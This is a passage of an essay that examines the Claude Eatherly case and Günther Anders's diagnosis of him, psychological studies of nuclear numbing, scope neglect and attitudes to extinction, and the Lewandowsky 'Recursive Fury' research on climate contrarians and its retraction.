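Bryden thought this way of arguing was unfair to the other airmen. By his count, forty-two men flew with Eatherly and obeyed what seemed to them a terrible but necessary order. Some may have been numb, while others may have thought about it and concluded that the bomb would shorten the war. Bryden wrote that Anders, by treating them all as parts of a machine, was denying their right to use their own reason and disagree.

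Anders also confused the claim that Eatherly's guilt was fitting with the claim that Eatherly was well. A man can have excellent reasons for remorse and still lose his mind over it. Anders came close to saying so himself, even though he was defending Eatherly's sanity, when he quoted to Kennedy the playwright Lessing's line that anyone who doesn't lose his mind over certain things has none to lose.

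It is also hard to say what Eatherly could have done to make Anders think him ill. In his first letter, Anders wrote that Eatherly's panicky, uncoordinated behaviour was almost a proof of moral health. After the 1961 hearing, where a witness had found Eatherly calm and quick-witted, Anders congratulated him on behaving "abnormally well". When Eatherly's letters became confused in the summer of 1960, Anders suspected that the hospital had drugged him. Any one of these readings might be correct, but Anders did not treat disorder, composure or confusion as evidence that Eatherly was ill.

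Anders had been more careful at the start of that year. He wrote to one of the doctors that his picture of Eatherly might be incomplete or even distorted, because Eatherly may have written to him only in his best moments, and asked the doctor to correct him if so. The doctor did not reply. A year later Anders told Kennedy flatly that the finding of insanity contradicted the facts, but he also proposed that psychiatrists from several countries, perhaps Sweden, India, Poland and Japan, examine Eatherly again. This would have been a real test if Anders had been ready to accept an unwelcome answer. Kennedy's office sent only an acknowledgement.

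Bertrand Russell, who wrote the preface, carelessly declared that no unbiased person could honestly doubt Eatherly's sanity after reading the letters. He also found it hard to believe that the doctors' testimony was sincere. Bryden read the same letters and thought their writer could have been either sane but not very coherent, or psychotic from time to time.

Anders himself makes the best criticism of such diagnoses in the correspondence. Dr Walter Ford, an official at the hospital, had remarked that one could not hope to change people with a "Dreyfus complex", meaning people who saw Eatherly as another Alfred Dreyfus, the French officer wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. Anders replied that by this method Socrates had an education complex and hungry people had a bread complex. He said the word implied, without any argument, that a person's aims had no justification. This is Lewis's complaint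 about Bulverism, and it is right, but it applies equally to Anders's own remarks that Truman had a small mind and that Eatherly's doctors lacked moral backbone.

### Huie goes to Texas

The American journalist William Bradford Huie noticed that none of the people who had written passionately about Eatherly had gone to Texas to meet him or check the facts, according to The Spectator's *The Hero and the Villain* (1964). Huie went to meet him, and checked the facts for *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) using air force and hospital records and interviews with Eatherly's friends and family.

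Huie's findings, as summarised in Time's *Atom-Age Martyr*, undercut the premise that Anders shared with the psychiatrists. Eatherly's crewmates said that he felt no guilt after the war and was annoyed that the crew of the Enola Gay, which dropped the bomb, got all the glory. The air force had eased him out for cheating in an examination, and he had then joined a plot to invade Cuba. In earlier stories he woke at night screaming about the bomb, but his wife said that he slept soundly. Huie thought Eatherly had discovered that strange crimes brought him attention and kept him out of prison. By the 1960s he was clearly enjoying himself, and Time quotes him telling Huie that in a hundred years he and Truman, "the hero and the villain", would be the only two Americans people remembered in connection with Hiroshima.

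Anders got some basic facts wrong. He told Kennedy that Eatherly had given the go-ahead for both atomic missions, but Eatherly did not fly on the day of the Nagasaki raid. He also told a Texas judge that Eatherly had seen a city vanish. Eatherly had not, which fits Anders's theory better, because the theory is about people who cannot see the effects of what they do. But it weakens Anders's other explanation, that Eatherly was behaving as anyone might after an appalling shock.

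In his foreword, Jungk recalled a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery to pray for forgiveness. The pilot had actually gone to run a chocolate factory, but Jungk called the rumour "more true than reality" because he thought somebody had to repent sooner or later.

Huie's book also had faults. Ronnie Dugger, a journalist who knew and liked Eatherly, answered it in *Dark Star* (1967). *The Eatherly Case*, a review of all three books in Commentary, credits Dugger with showing that Huie had left out relevant facts. For instance, Eatherly had cheated in the examination, but in such a peculiar way that he was almost sure to be caught. The reviewer also thought Dugger had largely refuted the charge that Eatherly committed odd crimes for attention and leniency.

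Dugger did not return to Anders's view, however. Like Huie, he had no doubt that Eatherly had been out of his mind at times, and both men reported that Eatherly thought so too. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either man's opinion alone. They differed about Hiroshima and about Eatherly's character and motives, so a shared view of the bomb can't explain why they agreed that he had been ill.

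Later writers have mostly kept the story of Eatherly's guilt. Texas Standard's *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* again described him as turning to petty crime to get the punishment he felt he deserved. Bauer (2018), in *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen*, briefly mentions Huie's doubts, then treats the case as a model of guilt in an age when people act at a distance through machines. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, focuses more on Anders's wish to make Eatherly a moral example and a symbol that could unite the movement against nuclear weapons.

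Bauer also quotes Dieter E. Zimmer, who wrote in *Die Zeit* in 1964 that people do get caught up in processes beyond their imagination and responsibility, and that the Eatherly affair was full of them. His examples were people like the reporter who touched up his story a little and the editors who each distorted it slightly more before passing it on. On this view, Anders could be right about modern life but wrong to use Eatherly as his example.

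### One hold-up, several explanations

In one letter, Eatherly described walking into a shop with a gun, telling the cashier to put the money in a sack, and leaving without it. A psychiatrist could call this a symptom of a guilt complex. Anders called such acts a demand for punishment, and Huie called them a bid for attention. All three explanations fit the robbery about equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer one of them.

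The writer's opinion of the bomb usually decided the matter. Huie saw the bombing as no different in kind from anything else a soldier does in a just war, so he thought Eatherly's remorse needed explaining. Anders, who saw it as mass murder, thought the lack of remorse needed explaining. In 1967 Joseph Marx interviewed the surviving crew of the Enola Gay and found them healthy and free of any overwhelming guilt. The reviewer quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Seven Hours to Zero* (1967) called this a whitewash because it ignored the fate of the pilot, who the reviewer said had broken down under the strain. The Enola Gay's pilot, Paul Tibbets, had not broken down, and the reviewer had apparently confused him with Eatherly.

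The reviewer in Commentary thought that Anders was right about Hiroshima and demonstrably wrong about Eatherly. The two questions are separate, because whether Eatherly was mentally ill does not determine whether the bombing was justified.

### What could have settled it

Bryden thought that only someone with Eatherly's full medical record could say whether he was still unwell. According to that record, the Veterans Administration raised his rating for service-connected mental disability to 100 per cent in January 1957. That was more than two years before Anders first wrote to him, and before most of the publicity, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to silence a famous critic. But a service-connected disability was not necessarily caused by Hiroshima, and the doctors worked for the government that had dropped the bomb, as Anders liked to point out. Some of their evidence was also poor.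 Ray Bell, a local reporter who covered the 1961 hearing, scorned the claim that a psychiatrist could tell a man's mental condition by shaking his hand. Bell then interviewed the six jurors and concluded that most of them had simply trusted the experts.

If Eatherly had been unstable before August 1945, Hiroshima could not be the whole cause of his troubles. Jungk wrote that he had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the South Pacific, and recovered within a fortnight. Bryden complained that Eatherly's pacifist friends played this down. But Time, following Huie, reported that he served in the United States until his unit was chosen for the atomic raids. If so, he could not have broken down after Pacific patrols in 1943. An interview in Smithsonian Magazine describes him as an unstable pilot whom Tibbets chose to keep. The interview is sympathetic to Tibbets,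 though, and by then Eatherly's later troubles were widely known.

Sources disagree even about what he did in 1946. The Commentary reviewer says that he flew into a mushroom cloud during the atomic tests at Bikini and received too much radiation. Time says that he tried to take part but failed to get a place. If he was trying to join more atomic tests a year after Hiroshima, he probably wasn't yet consumed by remorse, though he may have come to feel it later.

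Fletcher Knebel and Charles Bailey, who interviewed many of those involved for their book *No High Ground*, judged that Eatherly was more deeply affected than any other American who flew over Hiroshima. Most of the others seem to have been troubled little more than they would have been by an ordinary raid. Eatherly broke down although he had already turned for home, and men who watched the city burn went on to lead normal lives, which suggests that the mission alone was not enough to cause a breakdown. To find out whether it contributed, it would help to know how often pilots who flew only ordinary raids ended up in hospitals like Waco. The comparison would not have changed Anders's moral view, since he already thought the other airmen's calm was a failing.

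By April 1960 Eatherly was telling a civil liberties lawyer that he had committed his offences in order to be punished, but he had already heard this explanation from psychiatrists and read it in Anders's first letter. Bryden noticed how quickly he picked up other people's terms. Evidence from before the publicity would be much stronger. Jungk says that Eatherly used to post banknotes to Hiroshima, and that the money from the forged cheque went to a fund for the city's children. Bryden says the defence told the court about this fund, whereas Jungk says Eatherly did not mention it. A 1953 receipt from the fund would be better evidence that he felt guilty than anything he wrote to Anders, but Jungk does not mention one.

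## Nuclear numbing and scope neglect: what psychologists have measured

Anders claimed that people cannot feel in proportion to what they can destroy, but his only evidence was anecdotes and introspection. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the bomb. When he went to Hiroshima in April 1962, he was amazed that in seventeen years nobody had attempted a comprehensive study of what it had done to their minds. Zwigenberg (2023) explains in *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* that other researchers had been there before Lifton, but most wanted other things from the survivors, such as lessons for protecting Americans from attack or testimony that would help the cause of peace.

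Lifton interviewed seventy-five survivors over six months. He wrote in Partisan Review (1970) that he had picked about half at random from an official list, and the others because they had long been active on atomic bomb issues. Many had stopped feeling, a state he called psychic closing-off or psychic numbing. In a passage that Partisan Review quoted later that year, he gave the survivor's unspoken reasoning as "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place". Lifton thought the numbing often helped people by protecting them from a sense of complete helplessness, and he described it as reversible.

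Lifton (1970) then asked how far "we" had become prone to the survivor's numbing too, and he called part of his method speculative. He was less tentative in a later interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, where he says that Americans took in the possibility of the world's end and then suppressed it, so that it "became outside of awareness".

Extending the idea of numbing from Hiroshima survivors to the general public requires separate evidence. A woman who walked through the burning city and reports no feeling about it has presumably lost a feeling she would otherwise have had. A bank clerk in Ohio who reports no feeling about nuclear war may have suppressed his terror or may never have felt any, and we can't learn which from interviews in Hiroshima.

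Lifton also differs from Anders in thinking that the public has the fear and keeps it down. Anders thought that people mostly cannot produce it. If Lifton is right, there should be some sign of the hidden fear, and a vivid enough reminder might bring it out, whereas reminders shouldn't do much if Anders is right.

### What Americans told the pollsters

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly surveys of American adults between 1945 and the mid-1980s. She begins with a friend who has cancer and a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worries, doesn't seek support and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and adaptable, while others say she is denying reality. Fiske thought the average American was in much the same position regarding nuclear war.

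In a 1983 Gallup poll, roughly a quarter of Americans thought nuclear war very unlikely within ten years, another quarter fairly unlikely, and another quarter fairly likely. Estimates were higher for longer periods. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. The share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70%.

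When interviewers asked people what they imagined, they described ruined buildings more than dead bodies, and gave about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete detail. Hiroshima's survivors talked almost entirely about human misery. This difference fits Anders's remark that people who try to picture a destroyed city get only a blur, but people who have never seen something usually describe it more vaguely than people who have.

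People said they were afraid of nuclear war when an interviewer asked, but they rarely thought about it otherwise. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, yet almost none of them wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money.

Fiske's explanation was that most people did not believe they could do anything. Campaigners against nuclear weapons held only somewhat stronger views than everyone else, but they thought about the issue often and were confident that citizens could prevent a war. Survivalists, who were building shelters and storing food, thought a war was fairly likely and that nobody could prevent it. But they expected to survive it, and they did not report being worried. They had evidently noticed the danger, and their calm seems to follow from their other beliefs, which may have been wrong.

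Fiske also warned that fellow psychologists who were alarmed by the bomb could easily assume that everybody shared their alarm and had suppressed it. Some therapists reported deep-seated terror in their patients, but she doubted that these patients were typical, since people who seek out a therapist known to be a peace activist may differ from people who don't.

Fiske's defence of the ordinary citizen justifies inaction better than it justifies calm. If one person's letter to Congress makes no difference, it is reasonable not to write it. But a patient with an untreatable cancer is usually frightened even though nothing can be done. Fiske calculated that the public's own figures implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, so it is hard to say that the people who gave them were calm because they thought the danger remote. Perhaps they didn't mean the figures very seriously,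 since people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Fiske thought the question required in-depth interviews with a representative sample, and that nobody had yet done them.

Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, added that many of these reactions match how citizens respond to other political issues. If people are about as passive about farm subsidies as they are about the bomb, their passivity about the bomb is not a sign of a special blindness to the apocalypse.

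Researchers have done less since then than one might expect. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Kause, Fischer and colleagues, including Fiske, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles from after the Cold War. They saw renewed interest but only some movement away from scattered, one-off studies, and not yet a coherent research community. They excluded work on clinical mental health, where evidence of buried terror would be most likely to appear.

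Recent polls don't settle the matter either. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war*, 46% of Americans expect a nuclear war within ten years, and most are worried about living through it. Fiske's respondents also reported fear when asked, but it is harder to find out what they feel the rest of the time.

### A film that might have released the fear

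In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. So many researchers studied its effects that their studies became the largest single source of data for Fiske's review. The film was also a rough test of Lifton's theory, which implied that showing people what they were keeping out of awareness should cause a strong reaction.

The film made people more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some reported more worry, and the emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. People thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. Repeated studies found no change in the policies viewers favoured, and the White House did not receive a flood of calls. Some viewers rang antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. An earlier film about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had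 produced very similar results in 1970.

The test has a flaw, because on several measures people who hadn't watched the film changed as much as those who had. The publicity therefore probably mattered more than the film did. Even so, the results suggest that most people hadn't been thinking about nuclear war and that the film made them think about it for a while. They show little sign that people had been suppressing a great fear.

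A defender of Lifton could reply that the film had numbed its audience further, and some viewers did describe it as numbing. But others called it frightening, and the defender could explain that too by saying their numbness had lifted. By Popper's standard, the defender would have to name in advance a reaction that would count against Lifton's theory.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

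Surveys about a real threat can't easily distinguish people who are numb from people who trust deterrence. Experimenters can get round this by telling participants how many people will die and asking how bad that would be, or what they would pay to prevent it. Participants can answer without believing that the disaster is coming. If they are randomly assigned different versions of the question, sceptics and worriers should be spread about evenly among the groups, and any difference in the answers should come from the wording.

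The best-known experiment of this kind arose from the American government's need for rules on assessing damage from oil spills after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) reviewed a method that asks the public what it would pay. Economists testing the method asked people how much they would give to save migratory waterfowl from dying in oil. The average amounts barely differed between groups told that the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

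Scope neglect is psychologists' term for concern that grows far less than the number of lives or things at stake. One explanation is that people asked to pay to save birds from oil picture a single soaked bird and decide how much to pay by how that picture makes them feel, which is much the same however many birds there are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI may cause human extinction, has used such findings to explain why people take extinction lightly.

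Each person in the experiment saw only one number, so the results don't show that anyone believes 200,000 birds are worth no more than 2,000. Most people would probably offer more for the larger flock if they saw both. Someone with forty dollars to spare for wildlife might also give it in either case, without any failure of feeling. And even with random assignment, if people find it harder to believe that a scheme will save 200,000 birds than 2,000, their disbelief could cancel out some of their extra concern.

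The survey method remains in dispute. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) answered critics who had found a mistake in his earlier comment on their work. He corrected the mistake, said his conclusions still held, and defended eleven other things they had called mistakes, most of which he considered fairly standard practice.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argue that compassion can fade as the number of human victims grows, so that people may feel less for a group than for one child with a name and a photograph. They have borrowed Lifton's phrase for this effect. It goes beyond scope neglect because total concern can fall as the number of dead rises. If a person's concern instead rose by one unit with every tenfold increase in deaths, a million deaths would trouble him only twice as much as a thousand, but they would still trouble him more.

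*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) applied these ideas to nuclear weapons again, in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. It reports that psychic numbing and related biases increase support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. This is closer to Anders's concern than the bird studies are, because he feared that people who cannot feel mass death will find it easier to inflict.

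But in the same experiments, opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose, so these participants were evidently not numb to all numbers. Some of them may have been weighing one set of deaths against another. Others can dispute that moral judgment, but it is not obviously a failure to feel.

### The last fifth of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked whether people see anything special about extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. Parfit asked which step is worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone.

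If only the deaths matter, the first step is worse. With eight billion people alive, it adds 6.4 billion deaths, and the second step adds another 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second step was worse, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end the whole human future. He expected most people to disagree.

Among 213 British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the second step was worse than the first. Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third version added a reminder that humanity might have a long future if it survived, and a fourth stated that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with Americans, and the first and last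 versions with Oxford students.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

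Most of the pattern held up, but in the American sample the sterilisation version did not differ significantly from the original. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

The reminder is the most interesting version for the charge of blindness, because it told people nothing they couldn't have worked out for themselves. It more than doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, so many of the others had probably not been thinking about the future at all. A warner could fairly call that an oversight, and one sentence or two went some way towards curing it. (The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were hoping for.)

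Yet half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after reading it. Some may not have taken it in. Others may think that people who will never exist cannot lose anything. That is a respectable position in moral philosophy, and it would be unfair to diagnose them for holding it. The fourth version differs because it changed the facts, and someone who cares more about losing a wonderful future than an ordinary one is sensitive to the stakes.

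People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad. People devoted to reducing the risk of extinction consistently agreed with him too. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn of catastrophe, although those who already thought extinction uniquely bad would be more likely to take up such work.

### Accepting the numbers without acting on them

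Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed American and Chinese participants. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, and between 7% and 9% said it would be good. In the 2019 paper, 78% of Americans had called extinction bad, but they had only two answers to choose from, while the new surveys also offered "neither good nor bad".

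Answers about priorities depended heavily on how researchers asked. When the question stood alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it should be the top priority. The median American answer was 30%. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a danger that might kill everyone in a city of a million. This was meant to make them consider how much larger humanity is, and it partly worked, lowering the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

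The threshold could have fallen much further. Humanity is about eight thousand times as large as the city, so if deaths alone mattered, someone who would put the city first at a 10% risk should put humanity first at a risk of about one in 80,000. Hardly anyone reasons this way, and there are reasonable grounds not to, but the gap between 9.5% and one in 80,000 gives some idea of how weakly the size of a disaster affects people's judgments.

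Lowering the threshold did not change people's priorities. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring a current social problem) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.54 without the question about the city and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value (the size of an outcome times its probability) did not change people's priorities either.

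Of these results, this one comes closest to Anders's complaint about people who call out "I know, I know!" The participants revised their threshold, but their priorities did not change. They may have been numb, or they may have invented the threshold on the spot, in which case their priorities had no reason to change with it. They may also have doubted that more effort would help. Asked how far different actors could reduce the risk, they gave governments 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens 3.0, which recalls the sense of powerlessness that Fiske found forty years earlier. Coleman and colleagues treat expected value as a benchmark but acknowledge that there are other defensible ways to decide.

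### Whether numb people give lower odds

A doubter might accept everything so far and still say that the catastrophe won't happen. The experiments make it easier to criticise someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and is unconcerned, but they are much less useful against someone who has looked into the risk and puts it at one in a million. The experiments are sound because they stipulate the facts, but doing so also excludes the question this person is disputing.

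To apply this diagnosis to a doubter, a warner would have to show that people who can't feel or picture a disaster also underestimate its probability. The estimates that Coleman and colleagues collected don't support that. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though the two samples did not differ significantly. In an earlier survey of eighty extinction-risk specialists, which the paper cites, the median was 6%. Nobody knows the right answer, and the specialists may be wrong, but the public's estimates were about as high as theirs despite its scope neglect.

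Lay estimates of this kind depend on how the question is asked. In another earlier study, only 3% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years. The two findings are compatible, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century will naturally name a later date when asked when it will happen. But a pollster could make the public look alarmed or complacent by choosing one question over the other.

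The film *The Day After* provides a more direct test, since it gave people much bleaker pictures of nuclear war. If a weak imagination had been keeping their estimates of the likelihood of war low, the film should have raised them. According to Fiske, it had essentially no effect on those estimates. The evidence on campaigners, who had the most concrete images of all, is mixed. Some studies found that they gave higher odds than other people, but Fiske's own survey did not. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, because people who think a war is likely have more reason to picture it.

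## The "Recursive Fury" study of climate contrarians

Nobody knows whether the warners or the doubters are right about the odds of nuclear war, but on human-caused climate change the physics and the measurements support the warners, whatever psychologists find out about people who disagree. Climate change is therefore a good case for asking whether a diagnosis can be flawed even when the doubters are mistaken.

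The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, then at the University of Western Australia, suggested with two colleagues that people who believe in conspiracies are more likely to reject climate science. They had a reason to expect this. Anyone who rejects what nearly all the experts accept has to explain why the experts agree, and a secret plot would explain it. (So would a belief that scientists copy one another's mistakes, which involves no plot.)

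### A survey of blog readers

Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Gignac surveyed visitors to climate blogs between August and October 2010 for *NASA faked the moon landing—Therefore (Climate) Science is a Hoax*. Eight blogs that supported mainstream climate science posted a link to the questionnaire. The researchers also asked five sceptical blogs to post it, but none did. They received 1,377 responses and kept 1,145 after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and implausible ones.

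Participants said how far they agreed with statements about free markets, climate science and a dozen conspiracy theories, for example that NASA staged the moon landings in a Hollywood studio or that the British royal family had Princess Diana killed. The questionnaire also asked whether climate change was a hoax by corrupt scientists, but the researchers sensibly left that item out of their measure of conspiracy belief. Including it would have counted doubt about climate science in both measures and inflated the correlation between them.

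People who scored higher on conspiracy belief were somewhat more likely to reject climate science. The correlation was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Belief in free markets was a far better predictor, at about 0.8, but the title highlighted the weaker link with conspiracy belief.

Hardly any participants believed the theory in the title. A reader comment on dana1981's blog post *Climate denial linked to conspiratorial thinking in new study* (2015) quoted a newspaper column that put the number at ten, less than 1% of the sample. Jussim, Crawford and colleagues also wrote in *Interpretations and methods* (2016) that almost no one believed it, and complained that the original paper had obscured this by reporting correlations without simple counts. A correlation can appear even if nobody believes in a hoax. If people who doubt climate science tick "disagree" and everyone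 else ticks "strongly disagree", the doubters will score higher on conspiracy belief even though they also reject the conspiracy.

Jussim and colleagues also wrote that a mountain of evidence supports human-caused warming. They criticised the diagnosis and did not dispute the climate scientists' findings.

Some bloggers suspected that supporters of climate science had filled in the survey as caricatures of sceptics. The researchers had anticipated something like this and argued that individual pranks would only add noise unless a substantial number of people had coordinated their answers. This is a weak reply, because pranksters who shared a stereotype would skew the results in the same direction without coordinating. According to *Lewandowsky’s Fake Results* (2012), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, removing the most suspicious responses left one sceptic and four supporters of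 climate science who claimed to believe the moon landings were faked.

A later survey gives better reason to dismiss the suspicion. Lewandowsky's group repeated the work with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, recruited by a professional survey firm, and again found a correlation of about 0.2. The link is probably real, but it is too weak for us to infer much about any particular doubter. If all we know about a man is that he rejects climate science, we would almost certainly be wrong to guess that he thinks the moon landings were faked.

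### Objections as symptoms

Sceptical blogs attacked the paper for weeks after it became available in the summer of 2012. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2013) treated these attacks as data in *Recursive fury*. Two of them searched the web daily for posts about Lewandowsky. The team sorted the objections into ten groups and compared them with six criteria taken from earlier writing on conspiracy theories.

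| Criterion | What the coders looked for |
|---|---|
| Nefarious intent | The critic assumes that the people behind the official account mean to deceive |
| Persecuted victim | The critic feels persecuted, and perhaps heroic |
| Nihilistic scepticism | The critic refuses to believe anything that does not fit the theory |
| No accident | The critic finds a purpose in random events |
| Must be wrong | The critic gives up particular claims but stays certain that the official account is false |
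| Self-sealing | The critic treats contrary evidence as more evidence of the plot |

During the coding they added a seventh criterion, for objections about things that could not have affected the results.

The suspicion about fake answers met four of these criteria. Bloggers said that the survey's purpose was to make sceptics look like "nutters", which the coders counted as both nefarious intent and persecution. The coders also thought the bloggers were determined to find the result wrong. They called the objection self-sealing because the bloggers kept changing their account of what a fake answer looked like. The bloggers first suspected three people who had endorsed all or nearly all of the conspiracy theories, then about 120 who denied that fossil fuels warm the atmosphere at all, and then another 48 with extreme faith in free markets.

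The last complaint is fair and resembles Popper's about Adler, because the bloggers never said in advance what a fake answer would look like. But their suspicion was reasonable, and Lewandowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody can rule out such faking. The researchers could have answered the flawed version of the objection without treating it as a sign of how the bloggers think.

They chose not to assess whether the objections were valid, except for four that they judged plainly false. They saw this as a strength because it let them study how the critics reasoned without defending their own survey. It also means that a true accusation can meet the criteria as easily as a false one, and the Watergate reporters' suspicions would probably have met some of them.

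In one case, the bloggers correctly complained that the sceptical blogs had received their invitations later than the others. Emails released by the university confirmed the dates. The coders had found five of the criteria in this complaint. They pointed out that the delay could not have changed the data, because none of those blogs posted the link. That is a good answer, but having one doesn't distinguish this complaint from many ordinary objections.

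Two of the criteria, taken together, can also count against a critic whether he keeps an objection or drops it. If he keeps it after hearing the answer, he may be self-sealing, and if he drops it and raises another, he may be showing that the paper "must be wrong". For example, some bloggers claimed that different blogs had received different questionnaires. Lewandowsky explained that only the order of the questions varied, and the claim disappeared within a day. The coders still listed it under "must be wrong", though its disappearance might count in the bloggers' favour. They also coded the blogs as a group, which can make ten people with one objection each look like one person who keeps changing his objection.

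One commenter guessed that the survey was a decoy and that the real subject of study was the sceptics' reaction to it. The coders included this among the conspiracist hypotheses, while admitting that the existence of their article was consistent with it. They later said they had not expected the reaction and had decided to study it only after the accusations began to escalate, which is entirely plausible. But the commenter had correctly guessed that psychologists would study the reaction, and the coders counted that guess as an example of what they were studying.

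A diagnosis built from objections to itself always runs this risk, because the people it describes will usually object. Critics of this one, however, could disagree without being diagnosed if they didn't express suspicion. The team found two comments saying that the sample might be skewed because no sceptical blog had posted the link. Neither accused anybody of misconduct, and the team did not treat them as conspiracist. Freud usually didn't give his critics that option, but people with good reason to be suspicious could still be diagnosed for saying so.

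Some of the bloggers' claims did deserve the label. When one blogger could not open two of the researchers' websites, he accused the researchers of blocking him. Commenters then speculated that the researchers might unblock him just to make him look paranoid. The cause was most likely a fault in the connection to Australia, and the blogger came to agree within a day.

### A retraction on legal grounds

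*Recursive fury* appeared in *Frontiers in Psychology* in early 2013 and identified many of the bloggers. After complaints, the journal provisionally took down the link in March 2013 and retracted the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *Recursive recursiveness* (2015). Before the retraction, a notice on the article's page stated that the journal was investigating and that the article had "not been retracted or withdrawn".

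In its retraction notice, the journal wrote that it had found no academic or ethical problems, but that the "legal context is insufficiently clear". The researchers said they understood the decision and stood by their article. Within weeks, according to Retraction Watch, the journal issued a statement that seemed to contradict the notice. In *Recurrent Fury*, the revised version of the article, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2015) explained more specifically that the publisher thought it too risky to print an analysis that did not keep the bloggers anonymous. Three of the journal's editors resigned in protest. The University of Western Australia put the article on its website, where it stayed for over a year without any complaint or lawsuit.

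The retraction is poor evidence against the diagnosis, because a publisher may retract a sound article for fear of being sued. The finding that the article had no academic problems is not strong evidence for the diagnosis either, since competent researchers can still misread a group of bloggers.

The researchers' own account of this period would meet some of their criteria. They described private attempts to suppress their work and a "barrage of complaints", and they suspected their critics of an "agenda-driven" effort to discredit the survey. They may well have been right about all of it. If so, other people had given them reason to be suspicious, but their criteria apply whether or not an accusation is true.

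### Raters who did not know the source

For the 2015 version, the researchers removed the bloggers' names and paraphrased their comments. They renamed "nefarious intent" as "questionable motives" and "nihilistic scepticism" as "overriding suspicion". The two people who collected the original material had run blogs on the other side of the climate dispute, and two of the researchers had also written the first survey. To address this conflict of interest, two new co-authors who had not worked on that survey checked the coding, and a hired assistant searched for comments again.

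They also ran two new studies. In one, five psychology students sorted 508 comments into 38 possible objections without knowing what the research was about. At least three of the five agreed on 63% of the comments. This shows that the original coders had described the objections fairly, but not that the objections were conspiracist, because two people can agree that a comment alleges fake answers and still disagree about whether the allegation is reasonable.

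The researchers nevertheless used this sorting to estimate that 20% of the comments from the new search were conspiracist. They counted 77 comments that raised objections they had already classified as conspiracist. Of these, 27 said that people had faked their answers, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that objection was a sign of conspiracist thinking.

In the other, more informative study, three doctoral students wrote 43 criticisms of the original survey, with instructions to be as critical as their scientific training allowed. Twenty-five people, mostly students, then read these criticisms mixed with blog comments and rated each one from 0 to 9 on five questions. The table shows how often they gave the highest rating.

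| To what extent does the commenter... | Blog comments | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| believe the scientists had questionable motives? | 27% | 4% |
| express deep-seated suspicion? | 26% | 4% |
| see himself or herself as a victim? | 10% | 1% |
| firmly believe something must be wrong with the research? | 35% | 5% |
| offer a reasonable, well-thought-out criticism? | 3% | 8% |

This supports the researchers' main reply to their critics, that conspiracist reasoning has observable marks, which people can rate without knowing where a comment came from. *Recurrent Fury*, a set of questions and answers about the article from Shaping Tomorrow's World, adds that the researchers were classifying what people had written, not the people themselves, who could write differently tomorrow. It also points to a critique of their surveys, published in a psychology journal, that showed none of the marks.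 So the researchers recognised some criticism as ordinary, and the blind ratings could have contradicted them.

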